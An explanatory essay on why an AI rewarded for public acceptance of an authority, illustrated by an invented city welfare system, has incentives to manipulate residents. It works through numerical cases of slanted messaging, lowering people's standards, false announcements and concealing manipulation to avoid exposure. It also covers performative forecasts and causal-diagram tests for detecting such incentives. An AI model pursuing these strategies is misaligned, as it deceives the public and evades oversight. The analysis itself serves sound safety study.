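# AI systems rewarded for perceived legitimacy and their incentive to manipulate it

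## What perceived legitimacy is and how an AI could use it

Perceived legitimacy, or acceptance, is the belief among people who live under an authority, such as a government, a court, or a company that sets rules for its users, that the authority has the right to make decisions that bind them. Political scientists measure it, mostly with surveys. Designers of an AI system could use these measurements by telling the system to serve, obey or strengthen an authority according to how far people accept it. But people may accept an authority because it treats them well or because someone has manipulated their beliefs, and a measure of acceptance alone would be the same in both cases.

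Suppose a city lets an AI decide who receives welfare benefits. The AI reads each application, grants or refuses it, writes the letter explaining the decision, and answers residents' questions on the city's website. Every three months the city asks a sample of residents whether the city has the right to decide who receives benefits. The share who say yes is the AI's score.

The city is invented, but the setting is close to real ones. From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted an algorithm called Smart Check that used 15 data points to flag welfare applications for investigation, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. A city employee then checked each result. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials had followed the emerging best practices for such systems but found during the pilot that Smart Check still fell short on fairness and effectiveness. Amsterdam judged its system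 by how it treated applicants, whereas the invented city judges its AI by what residents think of the city's right to decide.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes normative from descriptive legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual right to rule, whatever people believe about it. Descriptive legitimacy, which is the same as perceived legitimacy, consists of people's beliefs about that right.

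Courts handle a legal version of the normative question. South Africa introduced an emergency grant in May 2020 and vetted applicants automatically. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) recounts how the High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, a ruling that the government has appealed. A poll showing that most South Africans were content with the system would not have answered the question before the judges. (A legal right is not yet a moral one, but opinion does not settle either.)

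The classic account of the belief in legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). People obey out of habit, for advantage, or from personal attachment, but Weber held that even together these motives are not a reliable basis for a system of authority, which normally also depends on people believing it is legitimate. He defined an authority's legitimacy, for sociological purposes, as only the probability that people will hold the appropriate attitudes to a relevant degree and act accordingly. He sorted the grounds of the belief into three types, all of which could be present in the city. Some residents could accept its decisions because the council passed the benefit rules by the proper procedure (legal authority), some because the city has always looked after its poor (traditional authority), and some because they are devoted to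 an exceptional mayor (charismatic authority).

Weber added that every system of authority tries to cultivate belief in its legitimacy. Gerschewski points out in *Legitimacy in Autocracies* that autocracies do this too, justifying their rule by appeal to religion, ethnicity or ideology. Authorities with very different claims to rule were therefore trying to raise acceptance long before AI existed.

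People may accept a government action as legitimate even when the government has no right to take it, or doubt a government that acts within its rights. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reports a survey finding from China that bare legality, meaning law without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of policies among respondents, even for the censorship of online speech. Anyone who thinks that a state has no right to censor its critics will see a government gaining acceptance for something it may not do. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) gives the United States and Britain of the late 2010s as examples of the reverse. By objective standards, both governments acted within long-established democratic procedures, yet many citizens doubted their legitimacy. The example is imperfect, because Levi traces part of the doubt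 to real wrongs, such as mass incarceration and questionable policing in the United States.

### From private belief to a recorded score

A resident's private beliefs, and what the resident says or does in front of others, lie between the city's right and the AI's score. Any of these four things can change while the others stay the same. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) draws part of this distinction by modeling a felt obligation to obey separately from actual compliance with the law.

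The usual term for the gap between private belief and public expression is preference falsification, which comes from the economist Timur Kuran. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the definitions in Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what the person actually conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. In the city, a resident whose rent depends on the benefit may privately think that the council should not decide such things through a machine, and still tick yes on a form with the council's letterhead.

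Researchers can estimate the size of this gap. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018 and asked them directly whether they trusted the central government. They also ran a list experiment, which lets people avoid stating a sensitive opinion outright. One group said how many of four items they trusted (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, the police) without saying which. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who trust the central government. This share was 76.7%, compared with 90.4% when people were asked directly. By this estimate, a large majority did trust the government, but almost 14 points of the trust people stated openly was not privately held. Earlier list experiments in China, which Nicholson and Huang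 review, found gaps from 4 to 28 points, so the exact size is uncertain. Trust also differs somewhat from belief in a right to rule, though people who are afraid to deny one will probably be afraid to deny the other.

Watching what people do instead does not solve the problem. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, explains that a person who joins a riot against the government may not want a new government, and may only think it dangerous to stay out. Quiet behaviour is just as ambiguous. Residents who do not appeal against a refusal may accept the city's right to refuse them, or they may think an appeal hopeless. Weber had earlier remarked that people sometimes submit because they see no acceptable alternative, and that whole groups may fake loyalty.

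The recorded score can then differ from public expression too, because it depends on how the question is worded, who receives it and who replies. If the AI also chose which residents got the survey link, the score could rise without any resident changing their answer.

### Standards and information

Private acceptance depends on a person's standards, which are what they require of an authority before accepting it, and their information, which is what they believe, correctly or not, the authority has done. In the simplest model, S is the set of things a resident requires of the city, and B is the set of things the resident believes are true of it. The resident accepts the city when S ⊆ B, meaning they believe it meets all their requirements. Real people weigh their requirements against each other, but this model is enough to show how standards and information interact.

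Suppose 100 residents all believe that the city applies the same rules to everyone. Forty of them need nothing more to accept the city's right to decide. The other 60 also require that a human official be able to overturn the AI's refusals, and 30 of those believe that such an official exists. Acceptance is therefore 70%. It would rise to 100% if the remaining 30 stopped caring about human review or came to believe in the official, whether the city had really appointed one or the AI's letters merely gave that impression. If a newspaper instead convinced everyone that no such official existed, acceptance would drop from 70% to 40%. If human review is in fact a condition of the city's right to decide, that right depends on whether the official exists, and none of these changes in opinion affects it.

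Some political theorists have argued that people's beliefs about what legitimacy requires matter separately from their beliefs about whether a given government has it. David Beetham objected to Weber that power over people is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not because they believe it is legitimate (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Levi reports research suggesting that citizens judge a government's trustworthiness by what they expect of it as well as what it delivers, and argues that good service is not enough without justifications that people accept. These standards change over time. Levi describes how industrial countries came to expect employers and states to protect workers, and how that expectation weakened when a more market-minded outlook took hold under Thatcher and Reagan.

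It is hard to tell from a legitimacy score whether people's information or their standards have changed. For two decades, Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, has asked Ugandans whether the tax authorities always have the right to make people pay taxes. *Ugandans support higher taxes for specific causes* (Male and Kansiime, 2026) reports that 84% agreed in 2017, 61% in 2019 and 66% in 2025. The drop between 2017 and 2019 could mean that Ugandans learned something about the tax authority, began to demand more of it, or felt freer to disagree aloud. The later, smaller rise may reflect a change in information, because the share who said that the government usually spends taxes on citizens' well-being grew from 46% to 56% between 2019 and 2025. But 59% also said that most or all tax officials are corrupt. Given that 66% accepted the authority's right to tax, at least about a quarter of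 respondents must hold both views, so their standards for that right evidently allow for dishonest officials.

### Why a designer might choose acceptance

Given these gaps, a designer might prefer to have the AI serve authorities that really have the right to rule, but philosophers disagree about what gives anyone that right. John Locke would require the consent of the city's residents, express or tacit. Joseph Raz would ask whether residents would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the city's directives than by judging for themselves. Jean-Jacques Rousseau would ask whether the laws behind the benefit have a democratic justification. A city could pass one of these tests and fail another. A designer who builds one of them into an AI imposes a contested moral theory on everyone the AI deals with, and would still need a way to measure whether an authority passes.

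Acceptance looks attractive by comparison because the city can find out what residents say by asking them, and residents judge by their own standards. Acceptance also has practical value. Weber thought that people behave more consistently when they believe an order is legitimate than when they follow it out of self-interest or habit.

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that public acceptance should be central to how governments regulate AI. Abiri defines legitimacy as a matter of "recognition, not metaphysical correctness", and separates it from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the public did not recognise its authority. Abiri cites the precedent of social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful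 of firms should set the conditions of online speech. Abiri proposes placing the rules for AI in venues that people already regard as authoritative, explaining them in locally familiar terms, and giving people a credible way to contest decisions.

Abiri's proposal does not include scoring an AI by the share of people who accept it. Abiri also warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that constrain nothing. A designer who reduced recognition to a survey figure would keep Abiri's reasons for caring about acceptance but drop the institutions meant to produce it.

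A designer who chooses to measure acceptance must still make a moral decision about whose acceptance counts. In Uganda, Male and Kansiime found that 71% of people with little or no experience of poverty accepted the tax authorities' right to tax, against 61% of the poorest. The city's score could reach 80% even if most residents who live on benefits rejected its right to decide, because a simple share lets the majority outweigh them. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has stressed that oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust, often do not see political institutions as legitimate.

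### Three roles for the score

How much this matters depends on how the AI uses the number. In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as the city's AI when it grants a claim or words a letter. An objective is what the agent's choices aim at, often written as a quantity to maximize. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. In training, developers use it to adjust the agent so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Reward and objective can differ because training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that it will aim at exactly that reward.

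The most direct use of the legitimacy score is to train the AI to maximise it. The city uses the share of residents who say yes as the AI's reward, and the AI learns to choose whatever decisions, letters and answers raise that share.

The score could instead determine which authority the AI obeys. For example, the city council might tell the AI to pay a group of claimants while the national welfare ministry tells it to stop. The designers might have instructed the AI to follow whichever body more residents accept as having the right to decide. The AI's objective could then be an ordinary one, such as processing claims correctly under the rules in force, and residents' acceptance would only determine whose rules those are.

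The AI might instead only forecast the score. The council wants to know in advance how residents will take a new rule, so the AI predicts next quarter's share and is rewarded for accuracy. If it forecasts 64%, a survey result of 61% lowers its reward as much as a result of 67% would. It gets no more reward for high acceptance than for low acceptance. But if it also writes the letters, it has some control over the number it is predicting.

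## Why rewarding acceptance gives a reason to shape it

When the city rewards its AI for the share of residents who accept the city's right to decide, it hopes that the AI will raise the share by deciding claims well. The AI could also raise it by changing what residents believe. The argument that the reward gives it a reason to do so has four premises:

1. The AI's score rises when acceptance rises.
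2. The AI can raise acceptance without improving the authority's conduct.
3. Doing this is at times cheaper than improving the conduct.
4. The AI is capable enough to find this out.

If all four hold, an AI that aims for a high score will sometimes do better by changing residents' beliefs than by changing the city's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and an AI can do that with a letter containing only true sentences.

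When the score is the AI's reward, it rises with acceptance by design. It is also fairly clear that acceptance can rise while conduct stays the same, because explanation alone affects it. Abiri cites research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the fairness of the process behind a decision, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them intelligibly. A resident might therefore accept a refusal that they would have rejected if the letter had explained it badly.

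A simulation in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) distinguishes acceptance from performance more clearly. A funding agency uses AI to review research proposals, but proposals arrive faster than it can review them. In the baseline run, public acceptance of AI review rises briefly and then collapses. In another run, each unit of public acceptance rebuilds the legitimacy of AI review about twice as fast, as it might after public consultation and explanation. Legitimacy then recovers completely, even though the backlog remains. The modellers chose the faster rate, so the result shows that legitimacy can recover without better performance, but not how often it does.

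Shaping beliefs is sometimes easier than improving conduct, and the city's situation favours it. If the AI halves its rate of wrongful refusals, applicants gain, but most residents never apply for benefits and will hear about the improvement only from the city or the press, if at all. A new page on the city's website can reach all of them. Greater accuracy also will not win over residents who object to a machine deciding at all.

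The AI could work this out by reasoning about residents. Training could also have the same effect through trial and error, by making the kinds of letters that preceded higher scores more common. Four surveys a year would provide very little data for training. The AI would learn much faster if the city tested different wordings on small samples of residents or trained it on simulated ones.

### Why an incentive is not a prediction

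The four premises establish that the AI has an incentive, meaning that some action open to it would raise its score. Predicting what it will do also requires knowing what it aims at, which training on a reward does not settle. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three views that people hold about powerful AIs. Such an AI may come to pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a set of context-specific habits, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these motivations could produce behaviour that earns high reward in training.

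Watching the AI may not reveal which goal it has. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing its grader's judgment and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In its first year, the city's AI might find plenty of errors that are easy to repair and that residents notice. It would repair them whether it cared about correct decisions or only about the survey. The two goals would begin to produce different behaviour once the easy repairs ran out.

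Tests of cheating suggest that whether models act on an incentive depends heavily on their training. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat during cybersecurity tests, by breaking the rules or acting outside the task. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models faced the same scenarios, so the opportunity to cheat cannot explain the difference.

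Neither test involved public opinion. A model that has learned not to cheat might still write slanted letters, because a persuasive letter breaks no obvious rule. AISI found that even when models acknowledged actions that AISI counted as cheating, they often described those actions as allowed.

### Splitting effort between repair and messaging

An invented example shows how the size of the incentive depends on how well messages work. The AI has ten units of effort to spend before the next survey. Spending x units on repairing errors in benefit decisions raises acceptance by 6√x percentage points, and spending y units on messages tailored to individual residents raises it by 8√y points. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the AI repairs the worst errors and sends the most effective messages first.

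Putting all ten units into repair gains 6√10, or 19.0 points, but a little more repair then adds much less than a little messaging would. An extra unit adds roughly 3/√x points in repair and 4/√y points in messaging, so the AI does best where these are equal, at 3.6 units of repair and 6.4 of messaging. Repair then contributes 11.4 points and messaging 20.2, for a total of 31.6. This is 12.6 points more acceptance than with repair alone, for little more than a third of the repair work.

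Suppose instead that residents mostly ignore the messages, which now gain only 2√y points. The best split is then nine units of repair and one of messaging, which earns 20.0 points, about 1 more than repair alone. Messaging still gets a unit, though it is only a third as effective, because the first unit of messaging adds 2 points, while the tenth unit of repair would add just under 1.

Even a small expected loss from detection would remove an advantage that small. The expected loss is the chance that someone exposes the messaging multiplied by the acceptance the city would then lose. If sending any tailored messages, however few, carries an expected loss above about 1 point, the AI does best to send none. With the effective messages, the loss would have to exceed 12.6 points. If the loss instead grew in proportion to the amount of messaging, the AI would send less, but under these formulas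 it would always send some, because the first messages add so much for so little effort.

The city might be able to fix the split by changing how it rewards acceptance. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a general version of this problem. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and an evaluator who cannot see the effort rewards the measurable features it produces. The evaluator cannot induce the effort it wants if the agent could improve its features by moving that effort into unwanted actions. If no such move exists, rewarding a simple weighted sum of the features is enough.

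One of their examples is a review site that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visits. A restaurant can buy fake reviews or fake visits, but improving the restaurant raises both numbers, so a balanced ranking can make real improvement the best investment. The city measures only the share of residents who say yes. Any payment that always rises with that share leads the AI to the same split, however steeply the payment rises. To change the split, the city would have to measure something else as well, such as the error rate.

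Rewarding an AI only when acceptance reaches a target changes its choice, and can change it for the worse. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who want to pass a cut-off and can either manipulate their score or improve. Manipulation takes less effort than improvement but raises the score less. People just below the cut-off take a chance on manipulation because a small boost may be enough. A firm that anticipates this sets a stricter cut-off and gets more improvement. By analogy, an AI with a target of 70% acceptance would have more reason to use messaging at 68% than at 50%, where messaging alone would probably not reach the target.

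An AI rewarded over a longer period can have more reason to fix a faulty rule than to persuade residents to accept it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares agents that never game a long series of tests with agents that never improve. In its simulations, never gaming was the best policy, though the designers had arranged the tests to encourage improvement. A corrected rule keeps producing correct decisions for years, while residents may forget a letter by the next survey. An AI rewarded only for the next quarter's result gets no reward for those later decisions.

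### Residents who discount the messages

Residents can guess that the city's AI gains from their approval, and may discount its messages. If they do, messaging seems unable to raise acceptance. Economists call it signal jamming when someone secretly inflates a signal that others use to judge them. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, examine whether such manipulation works in autocratic propaganda and banks' financial accounts when observers rationally allow for it.

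The classic model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output and pay according to the talent they infer from it. Managers could try to look more talented by working harder, but employers know this and subtract the effort they expect, so they are not fooled. Managers must still put in that effort, because anyone who did less would look less talented than they are.

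The same thing can happen in the city. Suppose the AI's real conduct would earn 60% acceptance. The AI can secretly make that conduct look m points better, but doing so reduces its payoff by the equivalent of m²/10 points. Residents subtract the inflation they expect. Whatever they subtract, the AI does best to inflate by 5 points, because going further would lose more than it gains. Residents who understand this subtract 5, which leaves the AI with 60 + 5 − 5 − 2.5 = 57.5. If it stopped inflating, residents would still subtract 5, and it would have 55. It would have 60 if it could prove to residents that it never inflates, but without such proof it keeps inflating even though nobody is fooled.

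In Holmström's model, managers work hardest early in their careers, when employers know least about them, and if talent never changes, the incentive eventually disappears. Similarly, a newly automated benefits office would have more to gain from inflated messages than one whose record residents have known for decades. Unlike a manager's extra effort, however, the AI's inflated messages produce nothing of value.

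Real audiences also discount less than these models assume. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) cites laboratory experiments in which people tend to believe what others tell them even when the speaker has an obvious reason to mislead. In Little's own model, credulous citizens believe government propaganda and informed citizens see through it. Both want to support a government that performs well, but they also want to act as others do, so the informed partly follow the credulous. If a quarter of citizens are fully credulous, and everyone puts three quarters of the weight on matching others, the formula implies that informed citizens act as if they believed 43% of the exaggeration.

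Informed citizens in this model keep accurate private beliefs and change only their behaviour. A legitimacy score based on behaviour or public statements would count that change as acceptance, so an AI could raise its score even if most people saw through its messages. Little also finds that the government tends to use the most propaganda where citizens respond to it least. Heavy exaggeration makes credulous citizens suspicious, and the government loses less from their suspicion when few citizens respond to propaganda in the first place.

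An AI rewarded for acceptance may have no incentive to manipulate its audience, even if that audience is gullible. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) model a regime that can pay to make itself look stronger to citizens, and assume that citizens take this impression at face value. A regime on the brink of collapse still does best to send no propaganda, while its opponents do send counter-propaganda. Similarly, messaging might not be worth the effort for an AI serving an authority that almost everyone rejects.

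### The threat of exposure

If residents found out that the AI had been manipulating them, acceptance could fall below where it started. There is some evidence for this from elections. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) used a nationally representative survey after Russia's 2016 parliamentary election to ask people about a hypothetical candidate of the ruling party, United Russia. When the survey described the candidate as having engaged in ballot-box fraud, vote buying or intimidation, respondents were less likely to support the candidate. Reuter and Szakonyi argue that weakly aligned voters already expect fraud, so that learning of it changes their votes less. Exposure would then cost an authority most among the people who trusted it. (Voting for a candidate is of course different from accepting a right to rule.)

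The threat of exposure gives the AI a reason to hide manipulation as well as a reason to be honest. Suppose that, with the effective messages, the AI would lose 40 points if exposed and has a 50% chance of being exposed. The expected loss of 20 points exceeds the 12.6 points that messaging adds, so the AI does best with repair alone, which gains 19.0. Now suppose it spends one unit of effort on concealment, perhaps by varying the letters so that residents who compare them see no pattern, and this cuts the chance of exposure to 10%. The other nine units, split as before, gain 30.0 points. The expected loss is now only 4 points, which leaves 26.0, so manipulation is again better than repair alone. With the weak messages, nine units gain only 19.0 points even before subtracting the expected loss, so concealment gives the AI no advantage over repair alone.

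In *A Model of Censorship and Propaganda*, a government faces a similar choice. Its propaganda works only if the citizen believes it, and outside information makes it harder to believe, so the government adds censorship, but only when the citizen is close to undecided. Censorship also has a downside for the government, which relies on the same outside information. The city's AI cannot censor a newspaper, but it answers residents' questions on the city's website and could leave out, for example, how many of its refusals officials had overturned.

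Exposure may not even reduce acceptance. Sonin (2025), in *The Reverse Cargo Cult*, asks why the Soviet Union reported 99.9% support in single-candidate elections when citizens knew they had no say. In Sonin's model, a lie that citizens can check changes how they see politicians and makes them less willing to replace the ones they have. Residents who caught the city's AI slanting its letters might similarly conclude that every city does this, and lower their standards instead of withdrawing their acceptance.

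### An AI that only forecasts acceptance

A designer could avoid this by rewarding the AI only for accurate forecasts of acceptance, provided nobody acts on the forecast and the AI has no other influence on residents. But the council wants the forecast in order to act on it, and residents may read it too.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Their example is a bank that estimates that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ tries to minimise its expected loss (a measure of error) on data from a fixed distribution. When predictions are performative, the distribution D(θ) depends on the model, and the quantity to minimise is

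PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce the loss. The model can predict the world better, or it can change the world into one that is easier to predict.

Retraining the model on new data does not reliably solve the problem. Perdomo and colleagues show that under certain conditions repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that best predicts the outcomes its own use produces. A stable model need not have the lowest loss, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest loss.

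The usual methods of rewarding honest forecasters don't solve this problem either. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on these rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would produce exactly that probability of a run.

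An AI rewarded by the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, would prefer a forecast of 10% or 90% to one of 60%. Its expected score is 0.82 for either of the first two but only 0.52 for the third, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. Announcing that a run is certain would raise the probability of a run to about 95% and the expected score to 0.89. The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly dishonest and very bad for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, forecasts that maximise the score are almost never exactly honest when they can affect the outcome.

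Better scoring rules can help in some cases. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in its own model of such events. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that no rule can provide their guarantee when there are more than two outcomes. The city could use such a rule to ask whether a majority will accept a new policy, but not what share will. Even a perfectly honest forecast could be one of several that would each come true if made.

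Published figures about public support can change that support. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, when about two thirds of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin. Some respondents were told that this was a strong and stable majority, and others that it was lower than in recent years. The unfavourable description reduced support by 6 to 11 points, while the favourable one had no detectable effect. Support also fell in a list experiment, the indirect method that Nicholson and Huang used in China, which suggests that people had really changed their minds.

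If residents' acceptance of the city responds in the same way, a pessimistic forecast would be more likely to be self-fulfilling than an optimistic one. An AI rewarded for accuracy could then have a reason to publish forecasts that damage the authority it works for. If it also wrote the letters to residents, it would have a reason to use them to steer acceptance to whatever level was easiest to predict.

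## The incentive in causal influence diagrams

The city's AI can raise acceptance by repairing errors or by sending persuasive messages, and a score that counts only acceptance rewards both. To tell these two methods apart, a designer needs to know which variables between the AI's decision and its score the AI has an incentive to influence. Causal influence diagrams give a precise way to work this out.

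### Nodes, arrows and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem with three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else in the problem. An arrow means that the first node directly influences the second. If the second is a decision node, the arrow means that the agent knows the first node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

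*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) uses the example of Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and decides whether to water the lawn. Watering is the decision, the greenness of the grass is the utility, and the weather and the forecast are chance nodes. Arrows run from the weather to the forecast and the grass, from the forecast to the decision, and from the decision to the grass.

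Calculating with the graph requires a rule for each chance and utility node. The rule determines the node's value from the nodes that point to it and some random factors. The decision node has no rule until the agent chooses one, called its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

An intervention sets a node to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rules for all the other nodes unchanged. If a hacker changed the forecast on Mr Jones's phone to rain, Mr Jones might leave the sprinkler off, but the weather would stay the same, because no arrow runs from the forecast to the weather.

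Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when trained to optimise an objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same method to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

### Incentives to control a variable

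*Agent Incentives* gives the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user to get clicks. The posts are its decision and the clicks are its utility. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both affect the clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the algorithm to use polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

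Political posts might attract clicks because the user already likes politics, or because the posts have changed the user's opinions. We can separate the two effects by asking how often the user would click on political posts if they held the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. If that differs from how often they actually click, part of the algorithm's score comes from its influence on opinions. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical (the clicks on political posts) depends on another (the opinions after apolitical posts).

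The general definition works the same way. Let X be any variable, d a decision the agent could have made instead, and X_d the value X would then have had. U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get from its actual decision if X nevertheless had the value X_d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where E stands for the expected value and o for what the agent observes before it decides. An earlier version by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, makes explicit that a single alternative decision d is enough. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains the idea by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through X and another that influences it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference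 to its utility.

The definition leaves out variables the agent cannot influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had defined a broader "intervention incentive", which an agent has on any variable it would benefit from being able to set at will. Mr Jones would have one on the weather. Carey and colleagues object that this overstates incentives. A chess program wins if its opponent resigns at once, so it would count as having this kind of incentive on the resignation even when none of its moves could bring one about.

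Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows where an instrumental control incentive is possible. Some set of rules that fits the graph would produce an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. The path is necessary because X_d always equals X if no path leads from the decision to X, and changing X does not affect the utility if no path leads from X to the utility. To see that the path is also sufficient, suppose that the decision can be 0 or 1 and that every node on the path copies the one before it. The agent does best to choose 1, and its utility would drop to 0 if X took the value that a decision of 0 would have given it.

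In the recommendation example, only the clicks and the user's later opinions lie on such a path. The original opinions also affect the clicks, but the posts come too late to change those opinions. The algorithm may therefore have an incentive to change the later opinions. If emotional users are easier to predict, for instance, it could get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

### The city's diagram

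In the city, the AI's decision covers both how it handles claims and what it writes to residents. Two paths lead from this decision to the score:

decision → conduct → information → acceptance → score

decision → messaging → standards → acceptance → score

Conduct is how the city treats applicants. Messaging can persuade residents to require less of the city. Every variable on these two paths meets the criterion, so the AI could have an incentive to influence any of them. The national economy may also affect acceptance, but the AI has no incentive to influence it because a city's benefits office cannot do so.

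The criterion also applies to the AI that only forecasts acceptance. If the council acts on the forecast, a path leads from the forecast through acceptance to the accuracy score, so the AI may have an incentive to influence acceptance.

The AI that obeys whichever authority more residents accept could also have the incentive. If claims are easier to process correctly under the national ministry's rules than under the council's, the AI would score higher once residents preferred the ministry.

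### An example with three options

We need numbers to find out which of the possible incentives the AI has. In this invented example, the AI has three options. If it does nothing, 50% of residents accept the city's right to decide, for a score of 0.50. If it repairs errors in benefit decisions, the score is 0.60. If it runs a campaign, the score is 0.70. The campaign works only by lowering residents' standards, persuading some of them that it does not matter whether a human official can overturn the AI's refusals. It does not change what they believe about the city's conduct.

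The AI's best choice is to run the campaign. If it did so but acceptance stayed where it would have been had the AI done nothing, the score would be 0.50 instead of 0.70, so the AI has an incentive on acceptance. If standards stayed where they would have been, the score would also be 0.50, because the campaign has no effect except through standards. The AI therefore has an incentive on standards too.

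Without the campaign option, the AI does best by repairing errors, which scores 0.60. If acceptance stayed where it would have been without the repairs, the score would be 0.50, so the AI still has an incentive on acceptance. Repairing errors doesn't change standards, so holding them at their do-nothing level leaves the score at 0.60, and the AI no longer has an incentive on standards.

Everitt and colleagues do not apply their definition to legitimacy scores, but the calculation suggests how a designer should apply it. An incentive on acceptance does not indicate a problem, because even an AI that can gain acceptance only by doing its job well has one. The designer should test for incentives on standards and on false information.

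An AI that repairs errors benefits when residents find out about the repairs, so testing for an incentive on information in general would not be enough. The designer can instead add a variable for residents' false beliefs about the city, with one arrow from messaging to this variable and another from it to acceptance. Suppose the AI could score 0.65 by falsely announcing that a human official now reviews every refusal. The table shows which incentives the AI has if it can choose only between doing nothing and one other option.

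| Other option | Score | Incentive on acceptance | Incentive on standards | Incentive on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| Campaign that lowers standards | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| False announcement | 0.65 | Yes | No | Yes |

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that humans can override. Overseers may stop using their veto because the AI's conduct has earned their trust, or because the AI has distorted what they see. Both causal paths pass through the overseers' observations, so both meet the graphical criterion. Clark proposes distinguishing them by assuming that the observations are truthful whatever the AI does. If the best result the AI can achieve stays the same under this assumption, the AI influences the overseers only through its real conduct. If the result gets worse, the AI was benefiting from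 the distortion.

Suppose the city's AI can choose between doing nothing, repairing errors and making the false announcement. It makes the announcement and scores 0.65. If residents always knew the truth, the announcement would have no effect and the best score would be 0.60, so Clark's test detects the deception. But the test would not detect the campaign, which scores 0.70 no matter how much residents know about the city. A designer therefore needs to test for incentives to change residents' standards as well as incentives to create false beliefs. An incentive to change standards does not prove manipulation, since the AI might change them with a fair argument.

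### What the graph leaves open

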